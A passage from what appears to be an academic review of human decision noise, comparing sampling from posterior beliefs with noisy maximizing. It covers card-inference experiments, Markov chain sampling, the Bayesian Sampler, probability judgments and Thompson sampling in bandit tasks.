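If both accounts predict the same spread of answers, it helps to know which stage of a decision produces the spread. *Noise in Cognition* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of noise. Sensory noise affects what a person perceives, response noise affects the final choice, and computational noise affects the operations in between.

*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) used a task in which sampling and maximizing with noise have different effects. People saw a sequence of 2 to 16 tilted patterns, about three per second, and thought of them as cards from one of two decks. The cards in each deck tended to tilt a different way, but the decks overlapped so much that a single card gave little evidence about which deck it came from. At the end of the sequence, people named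 the deck that the cards had come from. Another version of the task used three decks.

The ideal method is to convert each card into log odds, add them up, and choose the deck with the higher total. Response noise is added only to the final total, so its size doesn't depend on the number of cards. Computational noise is added at every card, so its variance grows as more cards are shown. Acting on one sample from an exact final posterior is a form of response noise, because it is equivalent to adding the same amount of noise to the log odds after sixteen cards as after two.

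The variance of people's choices around the ideal ones grew almost in proportion to the number of cards. This rules out both response noise as the main source of the variance and the idea that people do the inference exactly and then draw one sample from the result.

Sensory noise would also accumulate over a sequence, but it could explain the errors by itself only if people could barely detect differences in tilt of about 20 degrees. In a second experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues sometimes asked people to judge only the last card, and found that they could detect differences of about 2.4 degrees. When the researchers fitted all three kinds of noise together, errors in inference accounted for 89% of the excess variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second.

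People might make consistent errors in inference, such as always giving too much weight to the last few cards. A third experiment used the two-pass method to separate such biases from random error. Eighteen people saw the same sequences again much later, and none reported noticing. Because a consistent bias leads to the same answer both times, differing answers indicate random error. About a third of the departure from ideal choices came from consistent biases, including overweighting recent cards and cards that were nearly vertical or horizontal. The other two thirds came from random error, nearly all of it in the inference. With two decks, this randomness was equivalent to losing 29% of the information in every card.

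The division depends on the biases staying the same between the two showings, because a bias that drifted would look random. The researchers checked for slow drifts and found no sign of them. People also did not get better or worse during the experiment, so fatigue and lack of practice are unlikely explanations.

Inference also falls short of the ideal in other tasks. In *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart found that people were right 76.9% of the time in a sequential categorization task, compared with 87.0% for ideal inference, even after allowing for visual noise. Researchers explaining such a shortfall should test separately for the wrong strategy and for imprecision in carrying out the right one, according to *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*.

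### Whether computational noise comes from sampling

Drugowitsch and colleagues mention sampling as one possible cause of the randomness they found. If people evaluated each card by drawing a few samples, each card would add its own small error, and the errors would build up as observed. Sampling would then be part of the inference rather than a final step after it.

Other causes would have the same effect. Neurons might hold the running total imperfectly, so that it drifts over the several seconds of a sequence. Or people might have too little time to process one card before the next appears. Drugowitsch and colleagues note that showing the cards faster should reduce the noise if the total drifts, but increase it if people have too little processing time. They did not run this test. A sampler would probably also do worse with faster cards, because it would have less time to draw samples,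 so this experiment might not identify sampling.

A better test would use something that sampling predicts and other noise doesn't. Lengyel, Koblinger and colleagues looked for such a prediction about how uncertain people feel. People are usually thought to use time to take in more evidence, but they might instead use it to draw more samples from a posterior they already have. A few samples can fall close together by luck, so people who judge their uncertainty from them will judge it badly. With more samples, the uncertainty they feel should better predict how wrong they are likely to be. The researchers worked out how the correlation between error and felt uncertainty should behave under each view, and concluded from an orientation task that people use time mostly for sampling. This is more specific evidence for sampling than variable choices are, though it comes from one simple perceptual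 task and depends on people reporting their uncertainty well.

The evidence in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019) is harder to interpret. In six experiments, people judged the average tilt of an array of striped patterns. They allowed for the uncertainty well when the patterns were faint, but were overconfident when the patterns were clear and pointed in many different directions, which makes averaging harder. The researchers attribute this to people ignoring the noise that arises when they combine information.

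This finding is better evidence against the idea that people choose by sampling while having full access to the posterior than against sampling in general. The variability in a sampler's answers comes from the spread of their own belief, and someone with full access to the posterior should know about that spread. But someone who drew only two or three samples could be overconfident when the samples happened to agree.

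### Changing one's mind about gambles

People are also inconsistent in choices that don't depend on perception. Experimental economists have asked people to choose between gambles with stated prizes and probabilities, then repeated the same questions later. When the gambles are close in value, people reverse about a quarter of their choices. If someone chooses one gamble with the same probability p each time, they reverse their choice with probability 2 × p × (1 − p). A reversal rate of 25% therefore corresponds to choosing the favoured gamble about 85% of the time.

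Yet people rarely choose a *dominated* gamble, one that is worse than the alternative in at least one respect and better in none. This is informative because a dominated gamble can be only slightly worse. Suppose ticket A pays $10 if a coin lands heads and ticket B pays $9 if the same coin lands heads. B's expected value is 50 cents lower. If people valued each ticket separately and added random noise to each value, they should choose B about as often as any other gamble worth 50 cents less than its alternative.

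Sampling can explain why people don't choose B, but only if they imagine a single toss and apply it to both tickets. They will then never prefer B, since it pays less on heads and the same on tails. Someone who imagines a separate toss for each ticket will prefer B whenever they imagine tails for A and heads for B, which happens a quarter of the time. They will be indifferent another quarter of the time, and if they then pick at random, they will choose B 37.5% of the time in total. People who maximize with noise can also avoid B if the noise is in something that affects both tickets equally, such as how much they dislike risk at that moment. They might also notice that A is better before working anything out.

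The pattern therefore rules out large independent noise in each option's value, but it doesn't distinguish sampling from maximizing. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, explains inconsistent choice without assuming that people sample from a posterior or reason badly. Representing values more precisely would make choices more consistent, but the brain would use more energy, and on this view people's inconsistency reflects the best compromise between consistency and energy use.

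### Faint signals and ambiguous ones

Murray and colleagues suggest that people may be more likely to match when they perceive the evidence clearly but it is ambiguous. They contrast their own experiment, which used faint spots, with one by Gifford and colleagues, in which people heard clear tones and assigned each to one of two overlapping frequency ranges. A matching model fitted those choices well. The parabola experiment is similar to the tone experiment, because participants could see the dots clearly but couldn't tell which way the curve opened.

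That suggestion can't be the whole explanation. Acerbi and colleagues' participants could see the children and the ball, and Drugowitsch and colleagues' participants could see every card, yet neither group acted on one sample from the posterior. Practice is another possible explanation, since the clearest evidence against matching comes from people who had done such tasks for thousands of trials. But Acerbi and colleagues' participants did only about 1,200 trials, with a new prior on each one, and most were already much closer to maximizing than to matching.

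Some of the disagreement may come from how close the choices were. With a posterior of 0.55, about what the noisiest parabolas gave, a matcher chooses the better option 55% of the time and someone with a κ of 1.8 chooses it 59% of the time. With a posterior of 0.7, the figures are 70% and 82%. Both accounts predict a lot of switching on near-ties, so the problems on which people switch most are poor tests of matching against maximizing with noise. The evidence favours maximizing with noise for faint signals and practised observers. One-sample matching remains possible in some tasks with clear but ambiguous evidence, but it has done badly where researchers have compared it directly with less random rules, as in the displayed-prior experiment.

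## Whether successive samples are independent

Most of the tests so far compared maximizing with drawing an independent sample for each decision. But the usual algorithms for sampling from a complicated posterior produce dependent samples, each of which tends to lie near the one before. Someone whose brain worked like this would be biased towards their starting point, and their answers would drift from one to the next.

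### How a chain of samples works

The best-known family of such algorithms is Markov chain Monte Carlo. In its most common form, which *Noise in Cognition* puts forward as a rough model of what the brain does, a person considers one hypothesis at a time and repeats three steps:

1. Propose a hypothesis near the current one.
2. Divide the posterior probability of the proposed hypothesis by that of the current one.
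3. Move to the proposed hypothesis if this ratio is at least 1. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay put.

The hypothesis that the person holds at the end of each round is the next sample.

Suppose someone glimpses a cloud of dots and has this posterior over how many there were:

| Number of dots | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

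At each step, the proposal is one dot more or one dot fewer, with equal probability. Since 23 and 25 are each half as probable as 24, a person at 24 accepts either proposal half the time. From 25, they always accept 24 and accept 26 half the time. From 26, they never accept 27.

These rules keep the samples in the right proportions. In a long run, the person is at 24 on 40% of steps and moves from there to 25 a quarter of the time, so moves from 24 to 25 make up 10% of all steps. They are at 25 on 20% of steps and move back to 24 half the time, so moves back also make up 10%. Moves between the other neighbours balance in the same way. The person doesn't have to add up the probabilities of all the hypotheses, because the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels out of the ratio.

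The drawback is that the samples take time to move away from the starting point. In this example, each step removes on average a quarter of the remaining distance to 24, so if the person starts at 22, their average positions after each of the next five steps are 22.5, 22.9, 23.2, 23.4 and 23.5. The fifth is still about half a dot too low. Even after the effect of the start has worn off, neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.75. In a long run, seven of them give about as much information about the average as one independent sample.

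Whether two decisions are independent depends on where the chain of samples starts for each. If the chain continues from where the last decision left it, successive answers will resemble each other. This could explain why Vul and Pashler found that a second guess helped so little when people made it immediately after the first, but remembering the first guess would have the same effect.

If the same question always restarts the chain of samples in the same place, the answers share a bias. A person with this bias tends to repeat their mistakes, so they could agree with themselves more often than they are right, as Murray and colleagues' observers did. That result rules out independent draws from an accurate posterior, but not short chains.

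### Anchors, ambiguous figures and kept hypotheses

Tversky and Kahneman showed people an apparently random number and asked whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the UN's members. They then asked for a best estimate of the percentage. The estimates were biased towards that number, called the *anchor*.

Lieder and colleagues (2018) explain anchoring as a short chain that starts at the anchor. Each step takes time and removes less bias than the step before, so it can be rational to stop early. In the dot example, the first step from 22 removes 0.5 dots of bias and the fifth removes only 0.16. If the time a step takes is as bad as an error of 0.2 dots, the person should take four steps and accept a remaining bias of about 0.6 dots. But anchoring has other possible explanations. People may take the anchor as a hint, or it may bring to mind facts that fit it.

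Ambiguous figures are a more natural case for dependent samples. People see one interpretation of the Necker cube for a while before switching to the other. Someone who drew an independent sample at every moment would see the cube flicker. A chain of samples that moves by small steps stays near one interpretation until it crosses the improbable states between the two. If it crosses on 5% of steps, each interpretation lasts 20 steps on average.

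However, a chain with a fixed chance of switching makes very short views the most common, whereas people's views of ambiguous images typically last for some intermediate time. Gershman, Vul and Tenenbaum (2012) addressed this with a model that samples an interpretation for each part of the image, with neighbouring parts influencing each other. The model produced realistic durations, as well as the patchy mixtures and spreading waves that people report when each eye sees a different picture. The older explanation, that the neurons behind one view tire and the other view takes over, also accounts for realistic durations, so the durations alone don't favour sampling.

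People may also keep a hypothesis until evidence counts against it, much as the volunteers in the categorization experiment seemed to keep their rules. Bonawitz and colleagues (2014) proposed a strategy called *win-stay, lose-sample*. In one simple version, a learner holds a single hypothesis and, when new evidence arrives, keeps that hypothesis with a probability equal to its likelihood. Otherwise, the learner draws a new hypothesis from the updated posterior.

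Suppose that 40% of travellers start out believing that the bridge is faster and 60% that the tunnel is, matching the prior. The radio then reports a queue at the tunnel, which has a likelihood of 0.7 if the bridge is faster and 0.2 if the tunnel is. Each traveller keeps their belief with a probability equal to its likelihood, so 28% of all travellers keep believing in the bridge and 12% in the tunnel. The other 60% draw a belief from the new posterior, and 70% of them draw the bridge, which adds 42% of all travellers. In total, 70% now believe in the bridge, matching the posterior. Yet 63% of travellers hold the same belief before and after the report, compared with 46% if everyone had drawn again from the posterior.

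People may keep a hypothesis as evidence arrives and draw a new one from the posterior only when they give the old one up. Each person's successive answers then depend on each other, but the group's answers can still match the posterior at every stage. Bonawitz and colleagues gave adults and preschool children causal puzzles and asked for a new guess after each piece of evidence. The guesses were consistent with this strategy. It saves people from drawing a new sample every time, but it doesn't explain how they draw one from the full posterior when they give up their old hypothesis.

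### From a few samples to a probability

Anyone who draws only a few samples, dependent or not, also needs a way to turn them into a judgment. Suppose someone at a village fair wonders how likely they are to knock a coconut off its stand. They imagine one throw, and it succeeds. Their sampled success rate is 100%, but it would be foolish to conclude that a real throw is certain to succeed.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people correct for this with a second prior, about how large probabilities tend to be in general. In effect, people add β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to their samples. If the event has a probability of p in the person's own model of the world and they draw N samples, their average judgment is

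(N × p + β) / (N + 2β)

With β = 1, all probabilities are treated as equally likely beforehand, so one successful throw gives a judgment of 2/3 instead of 1. If all probabilities were equally common, this correction would cut the average squared error of a one-sample judgment from 1/6 to 1/18.

The price is that people's judgments no longer fit together. They often judge, for example, that someone is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people draw fewer samples for such a conjunction, because they have to check two things in every sample. Suppose β is 1, and someone draws 10 samples for an event with a probability of 0.20 but only 4 for a conjunction with a probability of 0.18. Their average judgments are

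(10 × 0.20 + 1) / 12 = 0.25 for the event

(4 × 0.18 + 1) / 6 ≈ 0.29 for the conjunction

The smaller sample pulls the judged probability of the conjunction further towards 0.5, which can raise it above that of the event that contains it. If the event had a probability of 0.7 and the conjunction 0.6, the judgments would be 0.67 and 0.57, and the conjunction would correctly be judged less probable. The theory therefore predicts the conjunction fallacy mainly for improbable events that differ little in probability.

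Costello and Watts had already explained many of these judgments with a model they called *probability theory plus noise*. In their model, people recall or imagine cases and report the proportion in which the event happened, but misread each case with probability d. The average judgment is then

(1 − 2d) × p + d

If people misread their memories at rate d, their average judgment is the same as the Bayesian Sampler's whenever d = β / (N + 2β). A misreading rate of 1/12 also turns 0.20 into 0.25, and a rate of 1/6 turns 0.18 into 0.29. For single events and conjunctions, we can't tell from average judgments whether people are correcting for small samples or misreading their memories.

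The two models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. In Costello and Watts's model, people count the icy days in their sample and then the frosty ones among them, so misreadings distort both counts. In the Bayesian Sampler, people imagine only icy days and correct the result as they would any other judgment.

Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about the chances of "icy" and "frosty" weather, and of "normal" and "typical" weather. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero on average under Costello and Watts's model but not under their own, the Bayesian Sampler. Seven of the eight sums differed from zero in the direction the Bayesian Sampler predicts. The Bayesian Sampler also best fit the average judgments of 40 of the 59 students, and of 52 of the 84 students in a second experiment with less closely related kinds of weather.

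The results were less clear when the models were fitted to the whole spread of each person's answers. The Bayesian Sampler did better if people drew at most 17 samples, but in the second experiment the noise model fitted more people when the researchers allowed 24 or more. Zhu and colleagues accept that if the noise model were changed slightly to let people sample icy days directly, all its average predictions would match the Bayesian Sampler's.

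### What the spread of judgments adds

The link between the mean and variance of repeated judgments provides a better test. Suppose an event never happens in a person's model of the world, and the person draws four samples each time someone asks about it. In the Bayesian Sampler with β = 1, all four samples are failures and the judgment is 1/6 every time. In the noise model with d = 1/6, the average judgment is also 1/6, but the number of samples the person misreads varies, so the judgment is sometimes 0, sometimes 0.25 and sometimes higher.

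In general, if m is a person's mean judgment of an event, the noise model predicts a variance of

m × (1 − m) / N

and the Bayesian Sampler predicts

[m × (1 − m) − d × (1 − d)] / N, where d = β / (N + 2β)

Both formulas give the most variation near 0.5 and less towards the ends of the scale. A theory that adds the same amount of random error to every judgment doesn't predict this. The subtracted term in the Bayesian Sampler's formula makes the variation disappear before the mean reaches 0 or 1. Typing mistakes and misunderstandings can't produce this effect, because they add variation.

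In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues looked for the subtracted term in the two earlier experiments and two new ones, in which people had judged every question three times, and found it in all four. The estimated number of samples was between about three and seven, and β was between 0.24 and 0.35. The effect was statistically significant in fewer than a quarter of individuals, so the evidence comes from groups. They show with simulations that three judgments per question are too few to detect the effect reliably in one person.

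The low β has independent support. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater had estimated how often people talk about different probabilities by counting phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" in a large collection of British English, and the best-fitting β was 0.27. But a low β weakens the explanation of conjunction errors. With β = 0.3, the average judgments in the earlier example are 0.217 for the event and 0.222 for the conjunction. Many individual judgments would still come out in the wrong order by chance, but the systematic error is almost gone. To restore it, people would have to draw fewer samples than in the example.

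Tests of the Bayesian Sampler support a correction for small samples, but they don't show whether the samples depend on each other, because the model assumes that they are independent. Some of the best evidence for dependence comes from rewording a question. People judge the chance that someone is a lawyer differently when the question asks about "a tax, corporate, patent or other type of lawyer". Mentioning common examples tends to raise the judgment and mentioning rare ones tends to lower it, although the category stays the same. The examples should make no difference if the samples are independent, but they can determine where sampling starts if each sample depends on the one before. A chain of samples that starts among rare cases spends its first steps near other improbable ones.

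### Choices, confidence and response times

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, by Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, combines the correction for small samples with a chain of dependent samples. It also adds a rule for when to stop sampling and lets the correction change with experience. In this model, if one answer was right on the previous trial, people add an extra imaginary success for it on the next.

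The running example is a display of 24 dots. A person has to say whether it contains fewer than 25. Each sample is a possible number of dots, and it supports one answer or the other. Suppose that "fewer" was right last time, so the person starts with two imaginary samples for "fewer" and one for the other answer, which makes the prior a Beta(2,1) distribution. The person then draws five samples, say 23, 24, 24, 25 and 26, of which three support "fewer" and two don't. Adding these to the imaginary ones gives a Beta(5,3) distribution, so the person judges the probability that "fewer" is right to be 5/8, or 0.625.

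The person can use the same five samples to answer other questions. They would report the latest sample, 26, if asked how many dots there were. For a range that they are 60% sure of, they would give the second-lowest and second-highest samples, 24 and 25. Such ranges tend to be too narrow because a few samples rarely include the extremes. The ranges people actually give are also too narrow.

In this model, people making a choice keep sampling until one answer leads by a certain amount, rather than stopping after a fixed number of samples. One of Vul and colleagues' models uses the same kind of rule. The rule explains why people are less confident in slow decisions. Suppose a person starts with one imaginary sample for each answer and needs a lead of two. If the first two samples agree, their confidence is 3/4. If it takes 100 samples to reach a split of 51 to 49, their confidence is 52/102,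 or about 51%. When an experimenter asks people to be careful, they need a bigger lead, which makes them both slower and more confident.

Errors also tend to be slower than correct answers when choices are hard and people take care, and faster when choices are easy and people hurry. The model explains the slow errors by the dependence between samples, which makes some runs lean strongly to one side while others hover around the boundary. The runs that hover take longer to produce a lead and more often end in the wrong answer. Fast errors come from the correction based on the previous trial, which gives the last correct answer an advantage. If that answer is now wrong, a few misleading samples are enough to produce an error.

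The model also predicts that comparing a quantity with a given number can pull later estimates towards that number or push them away. Spicer and colleagues found both effects when they asked people to make such a comparison and then estimate the quantity. When the true value was between 21 and 30, comparing it with 75.5 pulled estimates towards that number, but comparing it with 25.5 pushed them away. In the model, the pull occurs because the chain of samples starts at the comparison number. The push occurs because people stop sampling only once most of their samples lie on one side of the number, and then reuse those samples for the estimate. Earlier theories each predicted only one of these effects.

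Zhu and colleagues report that the full model, with one set of parameters, accounts for 22 such effects. A version with independent samples accounts for only 15, failing on anchoring, slow errors and the effects of mentioning examples, among others. This comparison is a useful test of whether samples depend on one another, although they did not simulate the effects of mentioning examples, which require further assumptions about where the relevant hypotheses lie.

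The model mostly matches the data in the direction of effects, but not necessarily in their size. No formula gives the probability of a particular series of answers, so researchers would have to fit the model by simulating it many times. No one has shown that data can determine all its parameters. Rival models that add up noisy evidence over time have fitted choices and response times in much more detail, though Zhu and colleagues point out that no single version covers as many kinds of judgment.

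### How answers fluctuate over time

If the chain continues from one trial to the next, people's errors should be related across trials. Asking someone for the same estimate repeatedly can show whether they are. *Noise in Cognition* describes an experiment in which a participant tried to press a key every three seconds, a thousand times in a row and without feedback. The intervals drifted, staying too long or too short for many presses in a row.

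Researchers measure how answers drift by separating a series of them into slow and fast fluctuations. If the answers were independent, fluctuations at all frequencies would be equally strong. If each answer were the last one plus a random change, the strength would fall with the square of the frequency. People's answers fall in between, with strength roughly proportional to 1 divided by the frequency, a pattern known as *1/f noise*. Each answer is therefore related to the one before and to answers many trials earlier.

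The simple chain in the dot example doesn't produce this pattern. Each sample has a correlation of 0.75 with the next but only about 0.003 with the one twenty steps later. Zhu and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that runs several chains at once. One chain samples the posterior, and the others explore flattened versions of it, where it is easier to cross between peaks. Chains sometimes swap places, which causes an occasional large jump.

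This algorithm reproduces three features of people's estimates: 1/f noise, more very large changes than a bell curve allows, and a tendency for large changes to follow large changes. In a task where people predicted prices, it fitted the predictions of the great majority of participants better than models without sampling did. But its large changes may be less extreme than people's unless the distribution it samples from also has many extreme values.

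The 1/f noise in people's responses could have causes other than sampling. It also appears in recordings of brain activity and in classical music, and a participant who presses a key for an hour may become more or less alert, which could produce it too. Changing how uncertain people are could separate these explanations. If their answers are samples, they should spread out when the posterior is wider, but there is no obvious reason for this to happen if the noise comes from changes in alertness.

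People's attempts to be random also provide evidence. When they try to name numbers from one to ten as if drawing them from a hat, they repeat themselves too rarely, choose neighbouring numbers too often and keep going up or down for too long. Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked people to name heights at random and found similar patterns, although the heights followed the real distribution quite well. One would expect this combination from a chain of samples that moves in small steps through a fairly accurate belief.

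The simplest chain would repeat itself too often because it keeps its current value whenever it rejects a proposal. In the dot example, it stays at 24 half the time. The algorithms that fitted best ran several chains and made proposals that tended to continue in the same direction. People who are trying to look random may also avoid repetition on purpose, so the task might not reveal much about how they think when they are trying to answer correctly.

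### Repeated judgments about causes

In *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2024) collected repeated answers to harder questions. Participants learned about systems in which one cause has two effects, with examples from economics, the weather and other topics. They were told whether some of the three variables were present and judged the probability of another. The researchers obtained 20 answers to logically the same question by varying the topic, swapping the two effects and asking about absence instead of presence. The analysis included 29 people.

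If the cause is present, each effect has a probability of 80% whether or not the other effect is present. But people gave higher answers when the other effect was present and lower ones when it was absent. Two answers from the same person to the same question differed by about 11 percentage points on average when the person knew the state of one variable, and by about 14 points when they knew two. Many answers were exactly 50%, especially when one effect was present and the other absent.

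A model with a short chain explains these patterns together. The chain moves between imagined cases by changing one variable at a time, and it starts with all three variables present or all three absent, because such cases come easily to mind. With the probabilities in this experiment, a step from the all-present case reaches a different case less than a fifth of the time. A short chain therefore contains too many cases in which the variables are all present or all absent, which makes the two effects seem more closely linked than they are. If the chain contains no case that fits the question, the person falls back on 50%. This happens most often when the question describes a mixed case.

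The chain model fitted best for 59% of people, and a model in which people reason correctly but respond imprecisely fitted best for 28%. The second model predicts the same amount of noise for every kind of question, so it can't explain why variability differed between questions. The chain model's success with the average judgments is weaker evidence for it, because researchers had built an earlier version to explain those judgments. Some answers of 50% may be guesses, so Kolvoort and colleagues combined each model with guessing.

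### How much dependence can explain

Dependent samples make the sampling hypothesis more realistic but also more flexible. A modeller can choose where the chain of samples starts, how far it moves, how long it runs and how people turn the samples into an answer. A short chain that starts at the most probable hypothesis would produce choices much like a maximizer's, so almost any result between matching and maximizing could fit some chain. The theory is easiest to test when an experimenter controls the starting point by supplying an anchor or mentioning a rare example.

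Simple correlations between successive answers are much weaker evidence. If each of someone's errors were three quarters of the previous one plus new noise, their errors would have the same correlations as the samples in the dot example. People may stay near their last answer because they remember it, want to be consistent or are slow to shift their attention, none of which requires sampling hypotheses.

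Evidence that successive samples form a chain does not by itself show that the brain is Bayesian. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm would work equally well on remembered frequencies or on a distribution that is not rational. The algorithm needs only relative weights for the hypotheses.

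## Choosing while beliefs shift

In most of the experiments so far, the evidence stayed the same while people answered, so any change in their answers had to come from the people themselves. In everyday decisions, the evidence rarely stays the same. The full sampling hypothesis says that people draw a new sample for each decision, from a posterior that may have changed since the last one. Their choices can then change because the posterior changed, because the new sample differs, or both.

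Suppose the traveller, who believes with probability 0.7 that the bridge is faster, hears a second report of slow traffic near the bridge just before leaving. The station broadcasts such a report with probability 0.3 on mornings when the bridge is faster and 0.6 on mornings when the tunnel is. The products are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the bridge and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the tunnel, so the posterior for the bridge falls to 0.21/0.39, or about 0.54. A maximizer who only wants the faster route still takes the bridge, but someone who acts on one fresh sample takes it about 54% of the time, down from 70%.

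If an experimenter asked this sampler to choose before and after the report, the two choices would differ 48% of the time. But they would differ 42% of the time even without a report, because the second choice uses a new draw. So the experimenter would learn very little from the switches about how far the belief had moved.

A belief can also change without new evidence if the traveller thinks the world may have changed. If the first report is an hour old and there is a 20% chance that the faster and slower routes have swapped since, the probability that the bridge is faster drops from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. When the belief is about a quantity, such as the average time a road takes, the possibility of change widens the belief. If the belief had a standard deviation of 3 minutes and the average may since have drifted with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the new standard deviation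 is 5 minutes, because the variances add.

Shifting beliefs can make choices vary even in people who never choose at random. Someone who thinks the world changes often gives old evidence little weight, so a few recent outcomes can reverse their preference. Suppose one lever pays on 70% of trials and another on 30%. A person who always picks the lever that seems better, but wrongly suspects that the levers sometimes swap payout rates, will abandon the better one after a short run of bad luck and return to it later. These choices can look like probability matching, even though no part of the process was random.

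Finally, the updating may be noisy. The second report should lower the traveller's log odds from 0.85 to 0.15, a drop of 0.69. If the traveller's brain overshoots and lowers them by 0.99, they end up at −0.14, and a maximizer takes the tunnel. Drugowitsch and colleagues found this computational noise when people added up evidence from cards, but here it alters a belief that the traveller will use again.

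### Thompson sampling

Psychologists mostly study such decisions with *bandit tasks*, named after slot machines. A person repeatedly chooses between options whose average payoffs they don't know, and sees a payoff only from the option they chose. The option that looks best so far is the safest way to earn something now, but another might be better. Choosing an option to learn about it is called *exploration*.

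William Thompson proposed a method in 1933 that explores by sampling from beliefs:

1. For each option, draw one possible average payoff at random from the current belief about it.
2. Choose the option whose draw is highest.
3. See what it pays, and update the belief about that option by Bayes' rule.
4. Discard the draws and start again for the next choice.

With bell-shaped beliefs, there is a simple formula for how often this leads to each choice. Let m1 and m2 be the means of the beliefs about two options, and s1 and s2 their standard deviations. If the draws are independent, the difference between them also follows a bell curve, with mean m1 − m2 and variance s1² + s2². The first option wins whenever that difference is above zero, so

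P(choose option 1) = Φ((m1 − m2) / √(s1² + s2²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. Suppose option 1 looks better by 2 points. If the standard deviations are 3 and 4, the chance of choosing it is Φ(2/5), or 0.66. If they are 0.6 and 0.8, it is Φ(2/1), or 0.98. A Thompson sampler therefore explores less as beliefs sharpen, without needing a rule for when to stop.

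Thompson sampling differs from posterior matching over which road is faster today. Suppose the traveller has become certain, after years of experience, that the bridge is faster on 70% of mornings. If they sample which road is faster today, they will take the tunnel on 30% of mornings indefinitely. A Thompson sampler would sample only from beliefs about how often each road is faster in the long run, not from the day-to-day variation. With no uncertainty left about that long-run frequency, they would take the bridge every time.

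Softmax also makes choices random, but in its usual form it depends only on how good the options look, not on how sure the person is. Another strategy scores each option by its mean plus an *uncertainty bonus*, which is some multiple of its standard deviation. Expected free energy also includes a bonus for information. The table applies each rule to the same two options, with option 1 still ahead by 2 points.

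| Rule | Chance of option 1 with standard deviations of 3 and 4 | Chance with 0.6 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Softmax with a precision of ½ | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Bonus of three standard deviations | 0 | 1 |

The bonus rule always picks option 2 when the beliefs are wide, because option 2 is more uncertain and choosing it therefore gives more information.

With two options, Thompson sampling always chooses the one with the higher mean more often. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* points out that this can fail with three or more. Suppose the traveller knows exactly how long the train takes, and thinks it is a minute quicker on average than either of two unfamiliar roads. If the belief about each road has a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the traveller takes the train only when the draws for both roads are slower.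 That happens 0.54 × 0.54 = 29% of the time, so the traveller takes each road more often than the train. Most experiments on the choice rule use two options, which separates the effect of randomness from that of an attraction to the unknown.

### Random and directed exploration

In *random exploration*, people choose more randomly the more uncertain they are overall, as Thompson sampling implies. In *directed exploration*, they favour the more uncertain option, as an uncertainty bonus implies. Researchers can tell the two apart by plotting the chance of choosing option 1 against how much better it looks than option 2, which gives an S-shaped curve. A bonus shifts the whole curve sideways, because people then prefer the more uncertain option even when both look equally good. Thompson sampling flattens the curve without moving its midpoint.

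Gershman (2018), in *Uncertainty and exploration*, varied the two kinds of uncertainty separately and found that people use both strategies. Gershman and Tzovaras (2018), in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, repeated the experiment with 116 people from a database of volunteers who had published their genetic data. Each person played 30 pairs of slot machines, ten times per pair. Each machine was labeled either "safe", meaning it always paid the same amount, or "risky", meaning its payoffs varied around a fixed average with a variance of 16. The averages came from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 100.

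When one machine is risky and the other safe, swapping their positions changes which one is more uncertain but not the total uncertainty of the pair. This swap shifted people's choice curves sideways, with no significant change in slope. Two risky machines have more total uncertainty than two safe ones, but in both pairs the machines are equally uncertain. People chose more randomly between two risky machines, which changed the slope of the curves with no significant sideways shift. Both results fit the predictions of a mixture of the two strategies.

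The researchers assumed that people learn as an ideal Bayesian would. The learning rate (the fraction of the surprise by which the estimate moves) is 100/(100 + 16), or 0.86, for the first payoff from a risky machine. That payoff cuts the variance of the belief from 100 to about 14. If two risky machines have each paid out once and one has an estimated payoff 5 points higher, a Thompson sampler chooses that machine 83% of the time. With the same gap after three payoffs from each, it does so 94% of the time.

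To combine the strategies, researchers use a formula that *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* sets out as

P(choose option 1) = Φ(w1 × V + w2 × RU + w3 × V/TU)

Here V is the difference between the means, RU is the difference between the standard deviations, and TU is √(s1² + s2²). The weight w2 measures directed exploration and w3 measures random exploration, while w1 allows for randomness that doesn't depend on uncertainty. Under Thompson sampling alone, w1 and w2 would be 0 and w3 would be 1. Gershman and Tzovaras compared four versions using a score that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better.

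| Terms in the model | Score |
|---|---|
| V | 13,493 |
| V/TU | 17,262 |
| V and RU | 12,874 |
| V, RU and V/TU | 12,689 |

Adding the Thompson term to the other two improved the score by 185 points, a large gain, but the Thompson term alone did far worse than a model that ignored uncertainty. The safe machines are probably part of the reason. After one try, an ideal learner knows exactly what a safe machine pays, so a Thompson sampler who has tried two of them never picks the worse one again, but people sometimes do. With a single weight to adjust, the model can fit those mistakes only by making choices between risky machines nearly random. People may well sample from their beliefs, but they also make errors that the width of those beliefs doesn't explain, and they have a preference for the unknown that Thompson sampling between two options doesn't produce.

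Fan, Gershman and Phelps found the mixture in larger groups, in two studies with 985 people in total (*Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*). They made people uncertain by letting the payoffs change. People used directed exploration, random exploration and a third, "undirected" kind that depends only on the difference in value, as softmax does. Those prone to physical symptoms of anxiety used less directed exploration.

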